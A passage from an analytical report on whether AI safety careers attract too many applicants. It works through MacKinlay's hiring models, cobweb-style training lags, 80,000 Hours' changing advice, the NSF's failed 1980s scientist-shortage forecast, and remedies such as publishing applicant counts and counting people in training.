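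### The field's gain from one more applicant

The second model covers the whole field over a year. There are K posts and N applicants, and employers can see exactly how good everyone is, so they hire the best K. Once there are more applicants than posts, each extra applicant adds one rejection and a small chance of a better hire.

In the simplest version, applicants' quality follows an exponential distribution, which has many ordinary candidates, fewer strong ones and no extreme outliers. Each extra applicant then raises the value of the field's work by m × K/N a year, where K/N is the chance that the newcomer gets hired and m is the value of the work an average applicant would do. With this distribution, m is also how much more a successful newcomer's work is worth, on average, than that of the person they displace.

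Suppose that m is $50,000 and that the gain lasts about three years, as Alice's discount rate implies. The best number of applicants then depends on which losses count when an attempt fails:

| Losses counted | Cost of one failed six-month attempt | Best number of applicants per post |
|---|---|---|
| Lost donations only | $9,000 | 17 |
| MacKinlay's estimate of Alice's own costs | $25,000 | 6 |
| All her lost pay and donations | $99,000 | 1.5 |

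The value of m is invented, and the figures in the table were calculated for this report. MacKinlay uses the first row for the field, arguing that private pay is a transfer between people and so cancels out in the total. But while Alice is not working, her old employer loses her work unless someone else takes over, so at least part of her lost pay is a real loss to society.

The ratios in the table count people, not applications. If there were 17 applicants per post and each applied for 12 posts, each post would receive an average of 204 applications. So hundreds of applications for a single post do not by themselves show that the field has too many applicants.

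The best number of applicants is larger if a few people are vastly better than the rest (a heavy-tailed distribution). With an exponential distribution, doubling the pool halves the value of the next applicant. With one heavy-tailed alternative, a Fréchet distribution with a shape of 2, doubling the pool lowers that value by only 29%, because the next person still has some chance of being exceptional. MacKinlay stresses that nobody has measured how talent is spread in AI safety. Alice doesn't know how it is spread or how many others are applying, and whether she should apply depends on both.

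### Does the model predict too many applicants?

MacKinlay's third model assumes that Alice knows this and counts only what she would add beyond the person she displaces. With an exponential distribution, that is m no matter how crowded the field gets, because a larger pool raises the quality of the displaced person as fast as that of the hires. If m is $50,000, a successful Alice would lose $28,000 a year by moving, counting the good she does, so she should stay and keep donating. With a heavy-tailed distribution, her expected advantage over the displaced person grows with the pool, and success in a huge pool suggests that she is exceptional.

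MacKinlay concludes that the second situation can attract far too many people. In one of his cases, the best pool size for the field is about 30,000, but people keep entering until there are over 400,000. He explains the difference by comparing a private hurdle of $690 with a public cost of $18,000.

This comparison is doubtful because the $690 comes from the cost of a single application, while the $18,000 is a full year of lost donations. By his figures, a whole six-month attempt costs Alice $25,000 and charities $9,000. Someone who pays the larger sum and counts only the difference they would make should stop applying before the pool reaches the size that is best for the field. His appendix gets the opposite result by assuming that one application has the same chance of success as the whole search. On that assumption, if each person made 12 applications, applicants as a group would receive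 about 12 offers for every post.

Even without exceptional people, MacKinlay's cases produce too few applicants. The models therefore do not establish that AI safety has too many, though it still could if people overrate their chances or overlook the people they would displace.

### Why mid-career people may lose most

MacKinlay thinks the problem is worst for mid-career people because they give up higher salaries than recent graduates do, interrupt a career and often stop donating. The interviews in *New talent* fit this account. The professionals interviewed had 15 years of experience on average, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences. Three said they could afford the attempt but knew others who could not.

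However, mid-career people may also have better chances. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), an anonymous count of 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on one day in June, found that 46% had explicitly senior titles and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small and leaves out the leading AI companies, and many of the senior jobs probably require experience in AI safety. One interviewee with about 15 years of experience in digital products found that organisations could not identify any use for those skills.

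The claim that young people lose less also depends on a short search. Suppose a doctoral student earns $40,000 a year less than they would have in the job they would otherwise have taken. Five years of study would cost them $200,000, eight times MacKinlay's figure for Alice's six months. The loss is smaller if they enjoy the work or other employers value the degree.

MacKinlay leaves out training, what people learn while trying, their enjoyment of the work and their dislike of risk. Most people would give a sure $25,000 loss more weight than his calculation does, because it treats every dollar as equally valuable. He also leaves out people who start organisations and so create jobs instead of competing for them.

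### The case for having too many

One argument for a large surplus is that employers can choose better people. MacKinlay's second model supports this, but only because it assumes that employers have perfect judgement. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best assessments are only moderately correlated with how well candidates later do the job. As described earlier, MATS applications accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.6. If employers did no better, the gain from a larger pool would be roughly 0.3 to 0.6 times as large, and the best number of applicants in the table's first row would fall from 17 per post to between 5 and 10. The true reduction may be smaller, since mentors never rated the people whom MATS rejected.

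People who do not get a post can still use what they learned, though the evidence is mainly individual cases, such as the five interviewed professionals who turned to their own projects. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes how its writer, while still a student, sent a senior Canadian official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks, so some benefit came without a safety job. The argument is stronger for general skills, such as programming or policy writing, than for a specialised technique that only a few laboratories use. It also depends on where people go, since someone trained in AI safety might later speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

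The strongest argument for a surplus is urgency. A reader commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* wrote that it "seems much worse to risk undershooting than overshooting" on how many resources the field gets and how quickly it gets them. McAleese had suggested that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem, citing about 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project, a figure he got from ChatGPT. The reader thought a few thousand might be enough but did not want to rely on it.

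In the earlier example with 100 vacancies and five-year training, entry at 40% of open vacancies produces roughly 430 more years of work than entry at 10%, based on the number of empty posts each year. It also trains 131 more people who never get one of the posts, which takes about 655 years of training. That is about a year and a half of training that leads to no post for each extra year of work. If the risk is as urgent as many in the field believe, this could be worthwhile overall, though not for those 131 people.

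In that example, the posts exist but there aren't enough people to fill them. If money or managers limit the number of posts, as they often seem to in AI safety, training more people gets more work done only by letting employers choose better candidates. The reader was writing about the field's resources in general and added that the field could already be using them much faster.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, by a first-year university student, estimates that one more early-career researcher does as much good as giving a few million dollars a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The inputs were meant to be sceptical, including a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% cut in the risk for each doubling of research effort. The student acknowledges that nobody has measured that 5%, and later endorsed the post only as an illustration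 of what such assumptions imply. One reader objected that the model ignored the possibility that safety research does harm, for example by making AI easier to sell. The estimate is also for an additional researcher, and an additional applicant adds much less if someone else would have filled the post nearly as well.

### A surplus that never corrects itself

A surplus of applicants can persist without the swings in entry that mark a cobweb cycle. Suppose a field fills 100 posts a year and 1,700 people apply, the best number in the first row of the table. Employers then reject 1,600 people every year. Nobody has misjudged the market, and the one-in-17 odds may be public. On Alice's figures, people who valued the work at about $216,000 a year would still find it worth applying.

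More accurate forecasts would not shrink this surplus. Advisers who counted only the benefit to the field would not shrink it either, because they would consider 1,600 rejections reasonable in exchange for better hires. The advice could be honest and well informed and still leave most of the people who follow it worse off.

A field can also have too many applicants on average and large swings in their number. If applicants react late, their number might swing between 1,000 and 2,400 around an average of 1,700. Better information about the pipeline could reduce the swings without changing the average. An adviser could lower the average by persuading fewer people to apply each year, but the number could still swing as much.

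### Judging the remedies

MacKinlay advises people to work out their break-even chance and test it at little risk, for instance by applying for a few jobs before leaving their current one. He also suggests using a career-transition grant application as a test, because a grant pays part of the cost and a refusal is a reason not to resign. But an interviewee who had made the move successfully called these grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside, so a refusal may partly reflect a lack of connections.

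He recommends that employers publish acceptance rates at each stage and tell rejected applicants roughly where they ranked. Seven of the interviewed professionals also wanted better feedback, and at least one organisation has tried giving group feedback based on the stage at which applicants dropped out. He thinks advisers should record their predictions of who will succeed and publish how accurate they were. He also wants someone to survey applicants about their costs and check whether larger pools still produce better hires.

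He also proposes a soft cap, where an employer pauses applications after receiving a certain number. If the employer in the opening example stopped at 100, applicants would save 1,600 hours. But a cap would favour people who heard about the job first, and in AI safety those are often people who already know the employer.

Sharing applications would save applicants time without shutting people out. One interviewee pointed to the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme in which graduates took a single assessment that every federal agency recognised. *Talent Constraints* suggests that fellowships could invite applicants whom other fellowships narrowly rejected straight to a later round. Twelve four-hour applications take 48 hours, while one shared assessment might take four, though a bad day would then spoil all 12 applications. The number of posts would stay the same,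 so applicants as a group would be no more likely to find a job.

Whether a remedy does good depends on whose losses count. Suppose a warning reduces applicants from 17 to six per post. In the exponential model, each hire's work would be worth about $52,000 a year less, or $156,000 over three years. The 11 people who stayed away would keep giving $99,000 to charity, which is less than the value of the lost work, so the warning harms the field. But by MacKinlay's estimate of private costs, those 11 people would save $275,000 between them, which makes the warning worthwhile.

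What people would do instead of AI safety work matters just as much. One reader of MacKinlay's essay was thinking of moving into AI safety but donated only to animal charities. Animals would bear the loss of those donations, and a count limited to AI safety would not include that loss. If the 11 people in the example had already lost their previous jobs, they would give up little by applying, and the larger pool would be better no matter whose losses were counted.

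## Would faster-updating advice reduce overshoot?

Advisers could make career advice more up to date in three ways, with very different results. They could report changes in the job market sooner. They could persuade students to give the latest vacancy figures more weight than older ones. Or they could forecast how many posts will be left at graduation by subtracting everyone already in training from the vacancies open now.

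### Three kinds of advice and 100 vacancies

In the earlier example, a field had 100 vacancies and training took five years. Each year, the number of people who started training was 40% of the vacancies they believed were open. The table shows how many start if the advice gives the number of vacancies a year ago, the current number, or the current number minus the people in training.

| Year | Year-old vacancy figures | Current vacancy figures | Current figures minus people in training |
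|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 9 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| 6 | 40 | 24 | 3 |
| 7 | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 onwards | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total trained | 272 | 232 | 100 |

Year-old figures add a class of 40 to the surplus, because students choosing in year 6 still see about 100 vacancies after the first graduates have filled 40 of them. Using current figures cuts the surplus from 172 people to 132, which is less than a quarter. Most of the surplus comes from the classes that enrol before anyone graduates, and even an up-to-date vacancy list does not show them. An adviser who subtracts the people in training reports 60 posts in year 2 instead of 100, so 24 people start training instead of 40.

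Subtracting people already in training from the vacancy figures fills posts more slowly. With current vacancy figures alone, every post is full by year 8. With the subtraction, 22 posts are still empty in year 8 and five in year 11. Over the whole period employers lose about 70 more years of work, but 132 fewer people spend five years each training for posts they never get. If the count of trainees were exact, students could respond more strongly and avoid the extra loss of work. A first class of 100 would fill every post in year 6, and nobody else would start training. If students responded that strongly to vacancy figures alone, 100 people would enrol in each of the first five years, and 500 would train for 100 posts.

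No real count would be exact. If the adviser knows about only half of the people in training, the total trained is 140, so even this count removes more than two thirds of the surplus. If the count is exact but half of the students ignore it, the total is 156. Students might also all ignore it, as they seem to have done in petroleum engineering, where enrolment kept rising after two professors published the figures.

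Counting the people already in training does not predict a demand shock, but it limits the damage. If half of the 100 posts disappear in year 4, advice based on current vacancy figures leaves 164 trained people for 50 posts, while advice that subtracts the people in training from the vacancies leaves 78.

The information delay matters more for short courses. If training takes one year, advice based on current vacancy figures produces no surplus in this example, while advice based on year-old figures produces a surplus of 12. So someone advising fellowship applicants could prevent most of the overshoot by keeping vacancy figures current, while someone advising future doctoral students needs to know who is already enrolled.

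### Why a stronger response can make swings worse

Putting more weight on the latest figures has a less predictable effect. In the wage model, the market is stable only if that weight is below 2/(1 + r), where r measures how strongly entrants and employers respond to pay. If r is 1.25, advisers who persuaded students to stop averaging and follow the latest wage would make the swings grow instead of shrink.

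Advice can also raise r, because r depends on how many people enter for each extra unit of pay they expect. A market with r at 0.8 settles even if students look only at today's wage. If a popular guide makes students respond 50% more strongly, r becomes 1.2, and a wage gap of 100 is followed by gaps of −120, 144 and −173. The guide could be accurate on the day of publication and still make the market unstable, because more people would act on the same news at the same time.

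In the vacancy example, however, averaging makes overshoot worse. If students weight the latest vacancy figure and their previous estimate equally, 272 people train, the same number as with a one-year delay. If they average the last five years, 312 do. A fixed set of vacancies only shrinks, so every older figure is too high, whereas in the wage model high and low years partly cancel out. Averaging helps in a market that swings around a steady level and hurts in one that fills up once, and a student in a young field can't easily tell which kind of market it is.

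### What 80,000 Hours told readers about cobwebs

80,000 Hours' undated page *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains the cobweb model to people choosing careers, using engineers as the example and drawing on a 2013 edition of a textbook by the economist George Borjas. It accepts the model's assumption that training takes time, but quotes Borjas's doubts about whether students choose careers based on current pay. Borjas still thought the evidence strongly supported cobwebs in many professional markets, a firmer conclusion than the studies of engineers and teachers allow.

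80,000 Hours recommends averaging a profession's past pay after adjusting it for inflation. This works well in the wage model. When r is 1.25, the swings grow if each class follows only the latest wage. If each class instead averages the latest two wages, a first gap of 100 is followed by gaps of about −13, −55, 42 and 8. Averaging two rounds makes the market stable for any r below 2, and averaging three does so for any r below 3.

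An average is much less useful in AI safety. For a five-year doctorate, averaging three rounds means using pay figures from today, five years ago and ten years ago, when perhaps a few dozen people worked in the field. Pay also hardly reflects a surplus, since it follows the wider market for AI skills. A student could instead average a measure of competition, such as the share of applicants MATS admits, but averages mislead when the underlying number keeps moving in one direction. For the summer cohorts of 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026, the average is 15%, more than two and a half times the latest figure of 5.7%.

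The page describes "year after bloated year" of graduates entering the market during a glut, but 80,000 Hours does not tell readers to check how many people are enrolled, which was the check that prevented the surplus in the vacancy example.

### How often the AI safety advice changed

The 80,000 Hours topic archive lists an AI safety reading list from August 2016, a review of machine-learning doctorates from June 2017 and a guide for engineers from November 2018. Catherine Olsson of Google Brain wrote the guide with the 80,000 Hours team. A podcast episode from the same period compared doctorates with faster routes through programming. According to *AI safety technical research career review*, a forum copy of a later 80,000 Hours review from when that review was new, technical research jobs "can be very hard to get".

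By August 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling strong software engineers in its review that they could apply for research jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning. It described the review as based on a "medium-depth investigation" and thanked three researchers for reviewing it, including Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Such reviewers know what good research requires, but they see the job market mainly from the employer's side.

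The biggest change of ranking came in late August 2024, when 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* moved governance and policy above technical safety research at the top of its list of careers. Several of its nine reasons concerned the work itself, such as industry resistance to regulation and the need for policies that make companies use safety techniques once researchers have found them. Others concerned the labour market: technically skilled people were choosing governance, the field was less developed than technical research, and there had been "a particularly large increase in the number of roles".

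Encouraging people to enter because posts are increasing follows the same rule that led 232 people to train in the example, unless the adviser also checks how many others are entering. Less than five months later, the US government froze most civilian hiring. 80,000 Hours could hardly have predicted the freeze, and its arguments for the importance of the work still held. But a reader who responded to the advice by starting a two-year policy degree would have committed for longer than the evidence about vacancies could justify.

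The organisation later narrowed its whole strategy to AI. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus*, it acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. In spring 2026 it added career reviews of fieldbuilding and advocacy, and an article by a staff member who had studied medieval history because she thought AI safety needed only technical people and money. The reviews, collected in 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, describe fieldbuilding as badly neglected and advocacy groups as growing, but list drawbacks such as the few obvious ways into fieldbuilding and the limited value of the experience outside AI safety. In May 2026, according to Qureshi's summary, Todd tied his advice to how soon AI might outperform people at most tasks.

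The advice changed at least every few years, and several times in 2026 alone, which is much faster than a student can finish a doctorate. Someone who enrolled in 2023 because technical research was at the top of the list would have seen governance overtake it in their first or second year, and the case for non-technical work grow stronger in their third. Frequent updates help people who have yet to choose, but they also mean students can't expect a ranking to last until they graduate.

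The organisation has also improved what it measures. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* describes a survey of 91 employers about its job board near the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours learned of about 181 new placements through the board. Among the 45 employers with usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates came through the board. The number of weaker candidates had grown since 2024, but employers' median score for the board was unchanged at 8 out of 10.

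These figures show how well the board serves employers, but not how many readers applied for jobs without success, which is what the next reader needs to know. Conor Barnes, who manages the board and may have the best view of the problem, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a call for more people to work on a problem "doesn't necessarily mean that orgs have the management capacity to absorb more people". He also thought that applicants with excellent credentials often do not quite fit the jobs.

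### A shortage of 675,000 scientists

The American government has already tried to give students a long-range forecast. In 1985 Peter House, head of a policy division at the National Science Foundation (NSF), began to study the future supply of scientists at the request of the NSF's director, Erich Bloch, who wanted the government to double the agency's budget. *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) recounts that House started from the fact that the number of college-age Americans would fall sharply through most of the 1990s. He assumed that a constant 4–5% of them would graduate in science or engineering, and that future demand would equal the record number of graduates in 1984–86. On these assumptions, universities would produce 675,000 fewer graduates than the country needed by 2006.

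The calculation did not estimate how many scientists employers would want. It only projected fewer graduates from fewer students, and counted the drop from the best years as a shortfall. An adviser could easily repeat this mistake in AI safety. The adviser might start from the 600 technical posts that McAleese counted in 2025. Growth of 21% a year, the rate implied by his fitted curve, would give about 1,880 posts in 2031. Growth of 10% a year would give about 1,060, and the gap between the two forecasts is larger than the whole technical field in 2025.

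The number changed as people repeated it. Marr, in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, reproduces a table that engineering societies compiled in 1990, tracing a story in a small Maryland newspaper back to the NSF:

| Source | Shortfall claimed | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished NSF drafts | 540,000, rising to 675,000 | 2000, then 2006 |
| Task force set up by Congress, 1988 | up to 560,000 | 2010 |
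| *Chronicle of Higher Education*, 1989 | 560,000 | 2000 |
| Women's College Coalition press release, 1989 | about 750,000 | 2000 |
| *Frederick Post*, 1990 | 750,000 | 2000 |

In 1990, Congress included a version of the shortage claim in a law on science education. Richard Atkinson, president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, called for 3,000 new four-year fellowships for doctoral students. According to The Scientist's *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage of Scientists*, he thought the country would not have enough scientists unless the government stepped in. House and a colleague later wrote that the shortfall had helped justify doubling the NSF's budget.

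Allan Bromley, the president's science adviser, told Mervis that clever students would see the numbers and head for the fields with predicted shortages, which could cause dangerous "oscillations in the system". A forecast can therefore cause the same crowding as a high wage if many people trust it and it doesn't account for their response.

The shortage never came. In April 1992 critics told a congressional subcommittee that many fields had a surplus (West 1992, *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*). House answered that he had described a hypothetical situation and never meant to forecast supply and demand. The NSF's new director, Walter Massey, conceded that others had used the projection "well beyond its limited utility".

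The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) reports on a 1998 workshop about why such forecasts fail, where Ryoo and Rosen presented their early work on engineers. It lists three events that the NSF's models missed. A recession cut education and research budgets, the end of the Cold War reduced defence work, and a change in the law let professors put off retirement. The models also ignored how markets adjust, such as through changes in pay, immigration and people moving between fields. Many young people who entered graduate school expecting plenty of jobs were "sorely disappointed", and the number of postdocs grew rapidly, especially in biology. The report does not estimate how many of these students enrolled because of the forecast.

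Better models would not have solved the whole problem. In a paper for the workshop, the economist George Johnson argued that pay and employment in a profession depend on at least ten outside factors, and that only two or three of these, mostly concerning the ages of the population, can be predicted well for 20 years. Vetter had similarly argued in *Supply and Demand for Scientists*, while others were predicting shortages, that demand for physicists depended on the missile-defence programme and demand for biomedical specialists on health budgets, and that people are bad at forecasting political decisions. She also noticed that new graduates were finding it harder to get offers than they had two or three years earlier. In this case the current job market was a better guide to the 1990s than the forecast.

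The National Research Council still thought that forecasters who regularly updated their models and admitted their limits would have made smaller errors and given earlier warning. This is plausible but untested, and updated forecasts would have helped only some students. Someone who started a doctorate in 1988 could have used a corrected forecast from 1991 only to decide whether to leave. In 1995 William Massy and Charles Goldman predicted a considerable oversupply of doctorates in most fields, but their model left out wages too.

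The failure is stronger evidence against forecasting demand than against counting people in training. One member of the board that advised House's part of the NSF called demography "the easy part" and demand the real issue. An adviser in AI safety could report how many people are in training, give a range for the number of jobs and leave readers to judge. The National Research Council recommended something similar. It thought students need a rough picture of their likely chances when they look for work, which requires recent data but not a census. It also advised the NSF to stop issuing official forecasts and concentrate on data, partly because people suspected that the NSF's predictions of shortages were linked to its own funding.

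That concern applies to AI safety, where the training programmes and advisers that know most about entrants exist to recruit people into the field. Coefficient Giving, which pays for much of the field, was 80,000 Hours' largest funder in 2024. This is a good reason for the programmes and advisers to publish raw numbers and let someone else make the forecast, though it doesn't make their advice dishonest.

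### Practical measures

Several measures could reduce overshoot or its cost, and they act on different parts of the mechanism.

| Measure | What it acts on | Who could do it | Does anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish applicants per post | Information delay, and queues that pay conceals | Employers, job boards | MATS for its own places, employers occasionally |
| Count people in training by subfield | Naive expectations | Training programmes and universities, through an independent body | Individuals make rough estimates |
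| Follow up rejected applicants | Entrants' beliefs about their chances | Fellowships, job boards | Apparently nobody in public |
| Train in stages | Training lag, by letting people react during it | Universities, fellowships, funders | MATS, through its extensions |
| Teach transferable skills | Cost of a surplus | Students, supervisors, course designers | Engineering and computer science, in practice |
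| Shorten training | Training lag | Training programmes | More than 20 fellowships |
| Steady the funding | Demand shocks | Donors, governments, AI companies | Anthropic and Accenture have five-year plans |

Applicants per post would be the easiest figure to publish. 80,000 Hours lists more than three thousand new jobs a year and could ask each employer for the number when a vacancy closes. The main objection is that raw numbers mislead. One hiring manager there described facing 500 applications and skimming past bland ones, although some surely came from people worth interviewing. Multiple and AI-written applications also inflate the numbers. Employers could instead report how many candidates reached each stage, as MacKinlay suggests, and how many they would have been happy to hire. A large number of applicants would probably mean a surplus of suitable people if that last figure were usually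 ten, but not if it were usually zero.

People training for AI safety are hard to count because a doctoral student in machine learning may join a safety team, a bank or neither. Recruiters also miss many candidates. According to *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* (2026), about half of the people who got the jobs 80,000 Hours ran searches for had never been in its candidate database. But in the vacancy example, a count that missed half of the people in training still removed most of the surplus. Fellowships could report their numbers by subfield each quarter, and supervisors could report how many of their students work on safety topics. The National Research Council warned that policies based on old evidence may do "too little too late, or too much too late", so a rough count this year would be more useful than a precise one in three years.

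Following up rejected applicants would show what happens to the people who lose out in a surplus. 80,000 Hours has begun testing a portal where users track their applications, which could supply much of this information if users agreed to share it. Successful people may be more likely to answer surveys, and repeatedly contacting a small random sample would limit this bias better than a mass email. Suppose MATS drew 200 names from its 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and contacted them until 150 replied, and 90 of these worked in AI safety a year later. Whatever the other 50 were doing, the share for the whole sample would lie between 45% and 70%, a much narrower range than the 2024 survey of MATS alumni left.

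Training in stages lets people leave before the end, but this reduces overshoot only if they learn of a surplus in time. In the vacancy example, graduates first miss out on jobs in year 8. If everyone with two years or less of training left at that point, the surplus would fall only from 132 to 100, because most of the others would be too far along. With a count of people in training, students could see the surplus coming by year 3 and leave much sooner. MATS already trains people in stages, but it extends most fellowships, so the stages rarely make anyone reconsider. The main drawback of stages is that students who face frequent reviews may avoid ambitious projects that take years to produce results.

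Transferable skills do not prevent a surplus, but they make it less painful. *The Engineering Labor Market: An Overview of Recent Trends* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018) reports that in 2013 only 38% of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers. Some of the others had chosen to move into management or better-paid work, so the figure reflects flexibility as much as disappointment. The National Academies noted that physicists who could not find jobs in physics have gone into finance. Universities, by contrast, hardly ever hire anyone from outside a department's own field. But general skills may not be enough to get a job in AI safety. Barnes thinks many of its employers want people who already know the field well, and the more time students spend learning its particular debates, the less of their training will be useful elsewhere.

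In the vacancy example, each year cut from training reduces the surplus by 40 people, until the course is down to two years. But short courses train more people in the same number of places. MATS runs three cohorts a year, so one place can train 15 people in the time a student takes to complete a five-year doctorate. If the number of posts is fixed and people keep applying regardless, the queue grows faster, although each person in it has lost less. Short courses also cannot supply experienced research leads.

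Steadier funding would address the largest changes in AI safety jobs so far, which came from donors and governments. If Congress had spread the doubling of the NIH's budget over 12 years instead of six, the budget would have grown by about 6% a year instead of 13%, and fewer students would have started doctorates during a boom that ended before they graduated. Donors to AI safety could pay for several years of salaries in advance, so that a collapse like FTX's would not cancel grants people relied on. Organisations could also seek several funders, since biomedical laboratories with more than one grant kept their staff when a renewal came late.

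The objection to steady funding is that it is slow to change. A donor who believes the most dangerous AI systems are three years away will want to spend quickly, and one who commits money for five years cannot easily move it from a weak organisation to a better one. A compromise would be to grow budgets quickly but give long notice before cutting them. If a donor promised never to cut an organisation's support by more than a fifth in a year, an employer with 50 posts would have to close at most ten in the first year, and students in training would have some time to adjust.
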